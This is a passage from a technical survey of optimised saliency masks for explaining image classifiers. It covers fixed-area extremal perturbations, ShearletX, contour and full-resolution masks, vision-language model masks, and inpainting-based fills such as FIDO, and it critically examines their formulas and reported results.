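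On GoogLeNet, Dabkowski and Gal's masks had a localisation error of 36.9%, against 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's. Part of the improvement may come from the masking network's pretraining. Its first half was a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which could help it find an object's outline whether or not the classifier under study uses that outline. Dabkowski and Gal also got clear masks from a smaller masking network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, so pretraining isn't essential. They acknowledge that a masking network may have its own biases.

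### Fixing the area

Penalty weights create another difficulty. The class score, the area and the smoothness have different units, so there is no principled way to trade one off against another, and different weights give different masks. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed the trade-off by choosing the area in advance. They look for the mask that keeps a fraction $a$ of the image and gives the highest score:

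$$m_a = \operatorname*{argmax}_{m\in\mathcal{M},\;\|m\|_1 = a|\Omega|} f_c(\Phi(x_0;m))$$

$|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of sufficiently smooth masks. The score $f_c$ is the raw one, before the softmax, and the fill is blur. They solve this for several areas and pick the smallest that reaches a threshold $f_0$, which they set to the score of the whole photograph:

$$a^* = \min\{a : f_c(\Phi(x_0;m_a)) \ge f_0\}$$

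The mask $m_{a^*}$ is the extremal perturbation. As Sarpong and Commey note, the result no longer depends on the weight of an area penalty.

Gradient descent can't easily enforce an exact area, so Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with the list they should form:

$$R_a(m) = \|\mathrm{vecsort}(m) - r_a\|^2$$

The target $r_a$ is a run of zeros followed by a run of ones, with the ones making up a fraction $a$ of the list. For a 4 by 4 mask that should keep half its cells, the target is eight zeros and eight ones. Once sorted, the full checkerboard and the two-row block both match it exactly, so their loss is 0. The ramp has a loss of 0.89. The faint checkerboard has eight values of 0.9 where the target has zeros, so its loss is 6.48. Comparing sorted values therefore penalizes faint patterns heavily, while squared or cubed total variation penalizes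 them only lightly. The loss still has a weight, but Fong and colleagues make it very large, starting at 300 and doubling it twice during the 1,600 steps.

A sharp checkerboard passes the area test, so something else has to prevent it. Ordinary smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of its surroundings, which pulls an isolated 1 down towards its neighbours and leaves a grey mask. Fong and colleagues take a maximum instead. They start from a coarse mask $\bar m$ and a kernel $k$, a small disc that is flat in the middle and fades towards its edge:

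$$m(u) = \max_{v}\; k(u-v)\,\bar m(v)$$

If $k(0)=1$, then $m(u)$ is at least $\bar m(u)$, so a value of 1 stays at 1. The new mask also can't change faster than the kernel. Suppose the kernel changes by at most $K$ per pixel, and let $v$ be the position that gives the maximum at $u$. The same $v$ is available when computing the mask at another pixel $u'$, so

$$m(u)-m(u') \le \big(k(u-v)-k(u'-v)\big)\,\bar m(v) \le K\,\|u-u'\|$$

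Swapping $u$ and $u'$ gives the same limit in the other direction. With $K = 0.1$, for example, the mask needs at least ten pixels to go from 1 to 0, which rules out one-pixel checkerboards and thin swirls.

This guarantee applies to the exact maximum, which would pass a gradient back to only one cell at a time during optimisation. Fong and colleagues therefore replaced it with a smooth approximation, a weighted average that strongly favours the largest values, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

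### Whether a smaller mask could work

Fong and colleagues make a strong claim for the extremal mask. They say that any smaller mask gives a score below the threshold:

$$\|m\|_1 < \|m_{a^*}\|_1 \;\Rightarrow\; f_c(\Phi(x_0;m)) < f_0$$

If this is true, a single mask would describe a whole family of edits to the image, because for any area below $a^*$, the best mask of that area fails to reach the threshold, so every other mask of that area fails too.

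The claim as written covers all masks, but "best" means best within $\mathcal{M}$, so the argument supports it only for smooth ones. A small, jagged mask could still succeed where a smooth one fails. Carter and colleagues' scattered subsets covered less than a tenth of an ImageNet photograph on average, which suggests how much difference the restriction to smooth masks can make, although the figures aren't directly comparable because their network, fill and threshold were different.

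The argument also holds only if the search finds the best mask at every area. Gradient descent finds a mask that it can't improve by small steps, but another mask of the same size may score higher. Fong and colleagues also normally tried only six areas: 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. An $a^*$ of 20% means that the search at 10% fell short of the threshold, but a 12% mask might have been enough. The procedure does establish an upper limit on the smallest sufficient area, because the search has found a smooth mask of size $a^*$ that reaches the threshold when the fill is blur.

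As evidence about how networks combine information, they report that the score rose with the area of the mask below $a^*$ for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. This test is quite easy to pass with only six areas. If $a^*$ is 10%, for example, only the 5% mask is smaller, so there is nothing to compare it with. Above $a^*$, keeping more of the image doesn't always raise the score. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. The mask may have removed distracting content, or the surrounding blur may have contributed to the score, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

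In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, another collection of photographs with labelled objects, the extremal masks scored 88.0% with the VGG16 network. RISE scored 86.9%, and Grad-CAM, which locates evidence using the activations of a late layer, scored 86.6%. On COCO, Grad-CAM did better, scoring 54.2% against 51.5% for the extremal masks. Fong and colleagues used smaller areas for COCO because its objects are smaller. Fixing the area therefore still requires a choice, but a list of areas is easier to understand than the penalty weight it replaces.

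In 2024, Singh and Namboodiri, in *Saliency as a Schedule*, objected to having to tune the area to the dataset and optimised all areas at once. They keep a single map $\tilde m$ that ranks the pixels, and make 20 masks from it by raising or lowering a threshold $t_k$:

$$m_k = \sigma(\tilde m - t_k)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1. Singh and Namboodiri choose the thresholds so that the masks grow in even steps from nothing to the whole image, then adjust $\tilde m$ to raise the class score summed over all the masks. Every larger mask contains the smaller ones, whereas Fong and colleagues optimise each area separately, which does not guarantee this. The method needs no area penalty, but Singh and Namboodiri still smooth the map because masks with independent pixels would be prone to adversarial patterns.

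### Penalising changes inside the network

In 2021, Elliott, Law and Russell, in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, put the constraint inside the network. They don't use a mask. They change the pixels directly, search for a small change that alters the label, and treat the size of the change at each pixel as its saliency. Normally this gives an ordinary adversarial example. Elliott and colleagues suspect that such examples partly exploit exploding gradients, where a small change to the input grows as it passes through the layers. They therefore penalise the distance that the activations in the network's intermediate layers move:

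$$\min_{x'}\; \big(M_c(x')-T\big)^2 + \lambda'\sum_{l}\|C^{(l)}(x')-C^{(l)}(x_0)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|x'-x_0\|_2^2$$

$M_c$ is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, and the target $T = -2$ corresponds to a clear change of label. $C^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$. The middle term is the perceptual distance, weighted by 10,000.

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the penalty reduced the localisation error from 46% to 43%, and multiplying the result by the gradient reduced it to 41%. Extremal masks had an error of 52% on the same test. The comparison slightly favours Elliott and colleagues' method, because they chose which layers to penalise using the first 1,000 of those photographs. The penalty evidently moves the changes towards the object. But a person still can't see the changes, so the method locates the object with an adversarial example and doesn't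 show how the classifier would respond if the object were missing.

### Masking edges and textures instead of pixels

Smoothness also limits which parts of an image a mask can separate. A mask that takes ten pixels to go from 1 to 0 can't keep the strings of a harp and remove the child behind them. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* that the pattern a classifier uses often overlaps with patterns it doesn't use, and that a smooth mask has to keep or remove both.

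Their method, ShearletX, masks a different description of the image. The shearlet transform $\mathcal{S}$ describes a picture as a sum of small, elongated ripples, each with its own position, size and direction. A coefficient gives the strength of each ripple, and the inverse transform $\mathcal{S}^{-1}$ turns the coefficients back into pixels. A strong edge produces large coefficients for the thin ripples that lie along it. The mask $m$ now keeps or replaces coefficients, so it can retain an edge in one direction and drop a texture in the same place. The objective is a form of preservation:

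$$\max_m\; \mathbb{E}_u\Big[f_c\big(\mathcal{S}^{-1}(m\odot\mathcal{S}(x_0)+(\mathbf{1}-m)\odot u)\big)\Big] - \lambda_1\|m\|_1 - \lambda_2\,\|\mathcal{S}^{-1}(m\odot\mathcal{S}(x_0))\|_1$$

The fill $u$ is random noise that matches the average and spread of the image's own coefficients at each size and direction. Kolek and colleagues preferred noise to an inpainter because a good inpainter might restore the evidence that the mask had removed. The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the number of coefficients low. The $\lambda_2$ term penalises whatever remains visible in the image, and Kolek and colleagues found it essential for removing blurry areas. There is no smoothness penalty, although the mask for a 256 by 256 image has 49 values per pixel, or about 3.2 million.

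Kolek and colleagues' defence against artifacts is a theorem. They equate explanation artifacts with artificial edges, such as the outline of a barn that appears in the masked image but not in the photograph. Mathematicians can describe the edges of a continuous image by its wavefront set, $\mathrm{WF}(x)$, which lists the positions and directions in which the image changes abruptly. For a photograph $x_0$ and the image $\hat x$ made from its masked coefficients, the theorem states

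$$\mathrm{WF}(\hat x) \subset \mathrm{WF}(x_0)$$

so masking creates no new edges. The proof relies on how the coefficients behave as the ripples get smaller. Where there is no edge in a given direction, the coefficients shrink faster than any power of the ripple's size. The mask multiplies them by numbers between 0 and 1, so they shrink at least as fast afterwards, and no edge can appear.

One step of the published proof needs more justification, namely that transforming $\hat x$ again gives exactly the masked coefficients. This is true when each coefficient is independent of the others, as in the orthonormal wavelets that Kolek and colleagues use for a simpler version, WaveletX. But an arbitrary set of shearlet coefficients usually doesn't correspond to any image, because shearlets are redundant and the digital transform has 49 coefficients for each pixel value. The inverse transform still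 gives a picture, but its coefficients will generally differ from the masked ones. The theorem may well still hold, since ripples that differ greatly in position or size hardly overlap, but the proof doesn't show this.

The theorem also doesn't rule out all mask artifacts. It applies to continuous images with unlimited detail, and it covers the explanation that people look at, whereas the classifier sees a version with added noise during the search. More importantly, a mask can build a misleading pattern out of real edges. In one of Kolek and colleagues' best examples, a network labelled a picture of hangers as a crab, and ShearletX picked out lines that do look like a crab. The network may have responded to those lines, but a search that can choose among millions of coefficients might also find a crab-like pattern that had little to do with the original decision.

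Kolek and colleagues tested the digital version with two scores. The hallucination score counts the edge pixels that appear in the explanation but not in the photograph, as a share of the photograph's edge pixels:

$$\mathrm{HS} = \frac{\#\big(\mathrm{Edges}(\hat x)\setminus\mathrm{Edges}(x_0)\big)}{\#\,\mathrm{Edges}(x_0)}$$

If the photograph has 1,000 edge pixels and the explanation adds 50 new ones, the score is 0.05. Lower is better. The conciseness-preciseness score rewards explanations that keep the class probability while discarding most of the image:

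$$\mathrm{CP} = \frac{\text{retained class probability}}{\text{retained image information}}$$

The score is the fraction of the original photograph's probability that an explanation keeps, divided by the fraction of the photograph's information that it keeps. An explanation that keeps 90% of the probability with 10% of the information scores 9. Kolek and colleagues measured information in three ways: by the entropy of the coefficients or pixels, by the sum of their absolute values, and by the sum of absolute pixel values for every method.

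The ShearletX experiments compared four methods on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 classifier. Unconstrained pixel masks had extremely high hallucination scores, while the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues, with an area of 20%, scored close to zero. ShearletX scored moderately worse than the smooth masks on average, but its worst cases were far better than those of the unconstrained masks. It beat the smooth masks on all three versions of the conciseness-preciseness score, and this advantage also held with areas of 5% and 10% and with another classifier. ShearletX took 54 seconds per explanation, compared with about 12 for a smooth mask.

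These results support the claim that ShearletX discards more of the image without drawing many new edges. They are weaker evidence that it avoids artifacts. Unconstrained pixel masks had the highest entropy-based conciseness-preciseness score, so that score can favor the masks that Kolek and colleagues reject. ShearletX also has an advantage on it because its objective directly rewards the score's ingredients, a high probability and few coefficients, while a smooth mask has to keep a fixed share of the image. The hallucination score is meant to catch the artifacts, but it depends on an edge detector, and the tabby cat mask changed the photograph so slightly that it would probably score well.

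### Mask shapes in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved in opposite directions, towards even simpler shapes and towards masks with no smoothness penalty at all. Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, allow the mask to be only a single rounded region. They choose a centre and describe the distance to the outline in each direction, $r(\theta)$, as a base radius plus a few waves around the circle. With five waves, the whole mask has 13 adjustable numbers:

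$$m(p) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\tau\,[\rho_p - r(\theta_p)]\big)}$$

Here $\rho_p$ is the distance of pixel $p$ from the centre and $\theta_p$ is its direction, so the mask is close to 1 inside the outline and close to 0 outside. The published formula has the sign in the bracket reversed, which would keep the outside instead. The sharpness $\tau$ increases during the search. The objective favours a small region that preserves the network's internal description of the image when kept and destroys that description when removed.

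Karimzadeh and colleagues compared these outlines with the smooth masks of 2019 on 100 ImageNet and 100 COCO photographs. They measured relevance mass, the share of the mask that lies on the labelled object:

| Photographs and network | Smooth mask | Extremal contour |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.806 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet, DINO | 0.758 | 0.814 |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 0.514 | 0.602 |
| COCO, DINO | 0.538 | 0.652 |

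The contours did better in three of the four comparisons, but all the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Finding a contour took 8.6 seconds, compared with 6.1 for a smooth mask, so having fewer numbers to adjust did not make the search faster. The evidence on whether the contours describe the network's behaviour is weaker. For DINO, a network trained on images without labels, the main results give a faithfulness correlation of 0.045 on ImageNet, while the appendix gives −0.033 for the same test.

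The mask also can't have a hole or a deep notch, because every point in it must be visible from the centre in a straight line. Karimzadeh and colleagues found that the method handles elongated objects and very similar classes less well. They say that it avoids adversarial solutions by construction. It does rule out scattered dots and fine swirls, but a simple outline can still mislead a classifier, which may take an oval cut-out for a balloon. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) uses similar outlines to find the smallest region that preserves or destroys a class. It also optimises them to represent a chosen class by themselves, or to act as adversarial patches over the objects in an image. Having few adjustable numbers therefore makes mask artifacts harder to produce but doesn't prevent them.

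Brinner and Zarrieß instead designed their penalties to allow more detailed masks than Fong and Vedaldi's. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, went further and dropped the smoothness penalty entirely. Their method, SEAMS, adjusts a mask at full resolution to preserve a chosen output $g$, such as a class probability or the network's internal description of the image:

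$$\min_{m,\,\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\big[\|g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde x)) - g(x_0)\|^2\big] + \lambda_\alpha\,\alpha$$

$\alpha$ is an upper limit on the average mask value, and SEAMS adjusts it along with the mask. To make the edited image $\tilde x$, SEAMS replaces removed pixels with a mixture of heavy blur and a distorted copy of the same photograph, which may be flipped, warped or recoloured. Then $\mathcal{A}$ randomly crops, shifts, rotates, blurs or recolours the whole edited image. These steps are much stronger forms of Dabkowski and Gal's changing fill and Fong and Vedaldi's jitter. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions is unlikely to survive both.

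Trędowicz and colleagues report that their masks are compact, stay similar when the search starts from different random values, and score competitively on deletion. The masks also did well on insertion, which restores the most salient pixels first and measures how quickly the class score rises. Stability is encouraging but doesn't rule out artifacts, because one that the network responds to consistently would also appear every time. Preserving the network's full internal description of the image is probably a better safeguard, since matching a long list of numbers by accident is harder than changing a single class score.

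Optimised masks now also explain models that answer questions about images in words. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, adapted an earlier mask method, iGOS++, to models such as LLaVA. An answer has many words and no single class score, so they first had to decide what the mask should change. They compare the probability of each token, a word or part of a word, with the original image and with a fully blurred one. In "Leonardo da Vinci", for example, the later parts of the name are easy to predict from the beginning and hardly depend on the picture. Xing and colleagues keep only the tokens whose probability depends strongly on the image and use the sum of their log probabilities as the score $f$. The mask then minimises

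$$f(\Phi(x_0;m)) - f(\Phi(x_0;\mathbf{1}-m)) + \lambda_1\|\mathbf{1}-m\|_1 + \lambda_2 e^{-\gamma t}\|\mathbf{1}-m\|_2 + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{BTV}(m)$$

with blur as the fill. The first two terms combine deletion and preservation. BTV is a form of total variation that tolerates edges in the mask where the photograph has edges too, and its weight is 10, compared with 1 for the area. The $\lambda_2$ term fades as the step number $t$ rises and only serves to stabilise the start of the search.

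On LLaVA-OneVision, a version that processes images at several resolutions, these masks had a deletion score of 0.295 on one set of questions, compared with 0.443 for Grad-CAM. For LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, a set of 300 questions designed to be visually difficult, blurring the entire image reduced the answer's probability by less than 30% in a quarter of cases, which left little effect for a mask to localize. Xing and colleagues also found correct answers for which the mask lay on an irrelevant part of the picture, and took these as a sign of poor visual understanding. A mask artifact could look the same, so concluding that the model relied on the wrong region requires a further test in each case, such as covering the region with a plain box.

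## Drawing the replacement from a model of natural images

Even a perfectly smooth mask leaves a patch of grey or blur in the middle of a sharp photograph, and few training photographs contain such patches. A search with a grey fill tests how the network's output changes when a region turns grey. It is more useful to test how the output changes when the region holds something else that could plausibly be there. Someone who covers part of a photograph with a hand imagines this kind of replacement, such as more sky, more grass or the rest of the dog, depending on what they can still see. Creating such replacements takes a generative model, a program that has learned from many photographs to produce new image content.

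### Averaging over what could be there

Call the kept pixels $x_K$ and the removed pixels $x_R$. For someone who knows only $x_K$, the probability of class $c$ is a sum over every possible fill, with each fill weighted by how likely it is given the kept pixels:

$$p(c\mid x_K)=\sum_{x_R}p(x_R\mid x_K)\,p(c\mid x_K,x_R)=\mathbb{E}_{x_R\sim p(x_R\mid x_K)}\big[f_c(x_K,x_R)\big]$$

The second step treats the classifier's output on a complete image as the probability of the class given that image. This calculation marginalises over the removed pixels. The classifier receives only complete images, so it needs no retraining and no special value for "missing". A grey fill is a special case of the same formula, in which grey has probability 1 whatever surrounds the hole. Nobody knows the true distribution $p(x_R\mid x_K)$ for photographs, so a generative model has to approximate it.

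Suppose a mask hides the middle of a photograph of a pond, and only three fills are possible:

| Fill | Probability of the fill | Probability of "drake" | Log-odds of "drake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| Reeds | 0.3 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| A duck | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Weighted average | | 0.27 | −1.24 |

The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log p - \log(1-p)$. The expected probability of 0.27 has log-odds of about −0.99, but averaging the three log-odds gives about −1.24, which corresponds to a probability of 0.22. The gap would be much wider if the classifier gave "drake" a probability of only 0.0001 for open water. The average probability would then fall to 0.22, while the average log-odds would fall to −4.74, equivalent to a probability below 0.01. An objective that averages log-odds therefore gives a lot of weight to fills for which the classifier's probability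 is very close to 0 or 1.

Either average also hides how much the classifier's output varies between fills. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) covers incomplete inputs in general, including masked images, and separates the uncertainty that revealing the missing part would remove from the uncertainty that would remain. With a fixed classifier and only two classes, "drake" and everything else, the pond photograph has a total uncertainty of 0.58 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of entropy. Revealing the hidden part would remove 0.17 nats of this on average. If all three fills had given 0.27, revealing it would remove nothing.

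In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues applied this kind of averaging to deep image networks. They started from a 2008 method by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko that treats one input feature at a time as unknown. To keep the average manageable to compute, the older method drew each replacement value according to how often it occurs in the data, regardless of the rest of the input. This is a crude approximation for photographs, because a pixel usually resembles its neighbours.

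Zintgraf and colleagues instead slide a window of 10 by 10 pixels across the image. A Gaussian model of small patches draws new contents for the window, given a ring of surrounding pixels about two pixels wide. They average the classifier's probability over 10 draws and only then convert it to log-odds, in base 2:

$$\mathrm{WE}=\log_2\frac{f_c(x_0)}{1-f_c(x_0)}-\log_2\frac{p(c\mid x_K)}{1-p(c\mid x_K)}$$

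This is the weight of evidence. If the whole pond photograph scored 0.9 for "drake", hiding its middle would give a weight of 3.17 + 1.43, or about 4.6. A negative weight means the window's contents are evidence against the class. A pixel's saliency is the average weight over all the windows that contain it.

Zintgraf and colleagues also filled the windows with patches from the same position in other photographs, ignoring the surroundings, and compared the resulting maps by eye. The maps from the Gaussian model lay more closely around the object. In a picture of a saxophone, the map made with patches from other photographs showed high importance for pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours.

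When the replacement depends on the surrounding pixels, a pixel is marked as salient only if its neighbours do not already determine its value and the classifier responds to it. If the neighbours do determine it, every draw looks much like the original and the score hardly changes. This removes many artifacts, but *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) warns that it can also hide pixels that matter.

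The method is slow. A 224 by 224 image has 46,225 window positions, so 10 draws at each position require more than 460,000 runs of the classifier. One image took 20 minutes with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG. A single sliding window also can't detect when two distant regions matter only in combination. Zintgraf and colleagues expected better generative models to improve the maps but require more computation.

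### How FIDO searches for a mask

Chang and colleagues combined a search over whole masks with a learned inpainter, a generative model that completes missing image regions from the remaining pixels. They called the method FIDO because it fills in the "dropout" region, the pixels that a random mask drops. In a talk about the work, they asked which region, "had it not been seen", would most have changed the classification.

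FIDO does not adjust a mask directly. It adjusts a keep probability $\theta_u$ for each pixel $u$, and draws masks of zeros and ones from these probabilities:

$$q_\theta(m)=\prod_u \theta_u^{\,m(u)}\,(1-\theta_u)^{1-m(u)}$$

The search then runs as follows.

1. Set every keep probability to 0.5. FIDO stores them on a grid of 56 by 56 and enlarges it to the size of the image.
2. Draw a small batch of masks, with each pixel kept or dropped independently according to its probability.
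3. For each mask, pass the kept pixels to the inpainter and take its fill $\hat x$.
4. Combine the two into a complete image, $\Phi(x_0;m)=m\odot x_0+(\mathbf{1}-m)\odot\hat x$.
5. Run the classifier on this image, compute the log-odds $s_c$ of the class, and add a penalty for the size of the region.
6. Change the keep probabilities slightly in the direction that improves the average result, and return to step 2.

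After 300 batches, which took about a minute per image on one graphics processor, the keep probabilities themselves serve as the saliency map. The objectives for deletion and preservation are

$$L_{\mathrm{del}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q_\theta}\big[s_c(\Phi(x_0;m))+\lambda\|\mathbf{1}-m\|_1\big]$$

$$L_{\mathrm{pres}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q_\theta}\big[-s_c(\Phi(x_0;m))+\lambda\|m\|_1\big]$$

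The published formulas swap the two size penalties, given the paper's convention that a mask value of 0 drops a pixel. As printed, the deletion objective would penalize only the pixels it kept, so it could lower the score and avoid the penalty by removing the entire image. The preservation objective would penalize only removed pixels, so it could keep everything. Chang and colleagues used preservation for most of their experiments, a choice that other researchers dispute.

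Step 6 needs a gradient, and a random choice between 0 and 1 doesn't provide one. A tiny change in a keep probability nearly always leaves the drawn mask exactly as it was. FIDO gets round this with the relaxation that Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, used to tune dropout rates. For each pixel, draw a random number $v$ between 0 and 1 and compute

$$\tilde m(u)=\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\tfrac{1}{t}\Big[\log\tfrac{\theta_u}{1-\theta_u}+\log\tfrac{v}{1-v}\Big]\Big)$$

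The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the temperature $t$ controls how sharp the transition is. FIDO uses $t=0.1$. With a keep probability of 0.7, drawing $v=0.5$ gives a mask value of 0.9998, while $v=0.2$ gives 0.005. The mask value exceeds 0.5 whenever $v$ is greater than 0.3, which happens 70% of the time, matching the keep probability. The mask value behaves almost like a random choice between 0 and 1, but it changes smoothly with $\theta_u$.

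The gradient is slightly biased because it belongs to the soft mask. This bias comes from the temperature. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which introduced the relaxation, shows that the relaxation becomes an exact discrete choice as the temperature approaches zero. But a lower temperature also concentrates the gradient on the few pixels whose draw falls near the borderline, which makes it noisy. Chang and colleagues got poor maps with fewer than four masks per batch, which they attribute to noisy gradients.

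Hard masks, whose values are all zero or one, suit an inpainter because its input must specify which pixels are missing. An inpainter has no natural way to treat a pixel left half visible by a mask value of 0.5. Hard masks also leave kept pixels unchanged, so they cannot darken every pixel slightly, as the tabby cat mask did.

### Six fills compared

Chang and colleagues ran the same search with six fills. They count the last three as generative because these fills depend on the kept pixels, although Local is only an average:

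| Fill | Content put in the hole |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average colour of the training photographs |
| Blur | The original photograph, heavily blurred |
| Random | A random colour with added noise |
| Local | The average of the kept pixels in a 15 by 15 window |
| VAE | The prediction of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and decodes it |
| CA-GAN | The output of a network trained against a second network that tries to tell its fills from real photographs |

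*Generative Image Inpainting with Contextual Attention* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) introduced CA-GAN, which fills in missing parts of a photograph in two stages. A first network produces a rough version of the missing content, and a second refines it, partly by copying features from similar patches elsewhere in the photograph.

Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs to see how much a fill by itself disturbs the classifier. Random gaps should leave the object recognisable, so a good fill should keep the class probability high. The VAE and CA-GAN did this much better than Mean, Blur and Random.

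They then used 1,971 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet classifier to measure the share of each mask that lay outside the labelled box around the object. The share was smallest with CA-GAN. They use this share as a proxy for the number of artifacts, but it also counts evidence from the background. In one of their examples, a photograph of a tench (a freshwater fish), FIDO marked part of the net around the fish. They interpreted the net as context that the classifier uses, but the measure would count any marked part of it outside the box as an artifact. The measure also misses artifacts inside the box.

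In another comparison, Chang and colleagues removed pixels in order of saliency from 1,533 photographs, filled the holes with CA-GAN, and counted how many pixels it took to lower the log-odds by a given amount. Maps made with CA-GAN needed the fewest. The researchers acknowledge that these maps have an advantage because the test uses the same inpainter. But maps made with Local or the VAE, which had no such advantage, also beat those made with Mean, Blur and Random.

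Chang and colleagues give the example of a photograph that the classifier scored 1.000 for "goose". When FIDO kept only a small region and CA-GAN filled in the rest, the score was still 0.999. They then removed parts of that region by hand. The score fell to 0.945 without the head and to 0.347 without the body, so the classifier could recognize this goose with very little of its head.

### Separating the search from the fill

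FIDO differs from Fong and Vedaldi's method in two ways: it draws hard masks at random instead of adjusting one soft mask, and it uses a learned inpainter. To find out which change mattered, Chang and colleagues tested each without the other on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the saliency metric, for which lower is better:

| Search | Blur | Random | CA-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soft mask | 1.097 | 0.912 | 0.535 to 1.426 |
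| Sampled hard masks (FIDO) | 0.763 | 0.784 | −0.092 |

The top row gives a range because Chang and colleagues tried eight thresholds for turning the soft mask into a hard one before passing it to CA-GAN. The best threshold gave 0.535 and the worst gave 1.426, which is worse than using no inpainter. The soft mask was still far behind FIDO even when the best threshold was chosen on the test photographs, which gave it an advantage.

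Sampling and CA-GAN each improved the score, and combining them improved it by more than the sum of their separate gains. Compared with a soft mask and blur, sampling alone improved the score by 0.33 and CA-GAN alone by at most 0.56, a total of about 0.90, while the full method improved it by 1.19. On this metric, switching from blur to CA-GAN within FIDO is equivalent to keeping the same class probability on a crop less than half the size. An inpainter evidently helps most when the search also clearly marks which pixels are missing.

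In the same experiment, however, FIDO's localisation error was higher with CA-GAN (52.1%) than with blur (48.7%). The two measures capture different properties, and they also conflict on the full validation set.

With the inpainter, FIDO still needed the older safeguards, a total variation penalty with a weight of 0.01 and a coarse 56 by 56 grid. When Chang and colleagues switched the penalty off and made the grid finer, CA-GAN produced far fewer artifacts than the mean colour but still left small ones outside the object. A stronger penalty removed more of them but risked removing real evidence too.

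The size penalty also mattered, because every method produced artifacts when $\lambda$ was low. Soft masks with blur had small patches and isolated pixels, while those with random colours had odd lines away from the object. Chang and colleagues themselves judged FIDO with CA-GAN to be the cleanest. A natural fill therefore works alongside the shape constraints, and someone using FIDO still has to choose the constraints' weights.

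### One fill for each mask

Averaging over possible fills requires several fills for the same mask. The slides by Chang and colleagues describe this average as a sum over all possible fills, which FIDO estimates by random sampling. However, the inpainters they used do not really provide several fills for the same mask.

For the VAE, Chang and colleagues used the decoder's average prediction because it worked better than drawing samples. They don't explain why, but *Pluralistic Image Completion* (Zheng, Cham and Cai, 2019) describes a general problem with conditional VAEs that may be relevant. A model needs several completions of the same partial photograph to learn how much they should vary, but a training set normally contains only one. The model then learns to reproduce that completion with little variation, so sampling from it may add noise without adding different content.

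CA-GAN gives only one fill for a given mask because its generator has no random input. The generator that Yu and colleagues describe takes the photograph with its holes in white and a map of the holes, and returns the finished image. Zheng and colleagues list CA-GAN among the methods limited to a single "optimal" result. Yu and colleagues note that a hole can have many plausible fills, but they trained the network partly to reproduce the original pixels.

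Local is also fixed once the mask is. Of the six fills, only the random colours differ from one draw to the next, and they are among the least natural. With a fixed inpainter $g$, the objective FIDO actually uses for preservation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q_\theta}\Big[-s_c\big(m\odot x_0+(\mathbf{1}-m)\odot g(x_0\odot m,\,m)\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1\Big]$$

which averages over masks but not over fills. In the pond example, an inpainter that always returned the likeliest fill would show open water and give 0.1 instead of 0.27. The mask would seem to have removed nearly all the evidence for "drake", although one plausible fill in five contains a duck. An inpainter that returned the average of the three fills would show a faint duck in murky water, and the classifier's output for that picture need not be anywhere near 0.27.

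Sampling masks partly makes up for this. Masks that differ in a few pixels give the inpainter different surroundings, so its fills differ too. But as the search converges, most keep probabilities move towards 0 or 1, so the sampled masks and their fills presumably become nearly identical. The optimiser can then adapt the mask to the peculiarities of one fill. Dabkowski and Gal varied their fill at random to prevent this. Drawing several natural fills for each mask would give the same protection without flat colours.

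The masks may also be hard for the inpainter to fill because they can differ from those it was trained on. Yu and colleagues trained their inpainter with a rectangular hole at a random position, while FIDO's first masks, with every keep probability at 0.5, scatter holes over about half the photograph.

### Newer inpainters

A test from 2026 suggests that this concern is justified. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, worked with LIME, which divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, removes random combinations of them and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. They filled the holes in three ways, one of which used a reimplementation of Yu and colleagues' inpainter in different software. They then measured how far the results were from real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a network's internal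 features on two sets of images. Lower is better:

| Fill | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|
| Each patch's own average colour | 30.5 |
| Yu and colleagues' inpainter | 56.5 |
| LaMa, an inpainter from 2022 | 6.7 |

The older inpainter did worse than flat colour, whereas Chang and colleagues found that CA-GAN preserves the class probability much better than the mean colour. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the holes had different shapes and the flat colours were chosen differently. Chang and colleagues used one mean colour for all photographs, while LIME uses the average of each patch, which leaves the photograph's colours roughly in place. The two results do show that an inpainter needs testing on the same kind of mask that the search will use.

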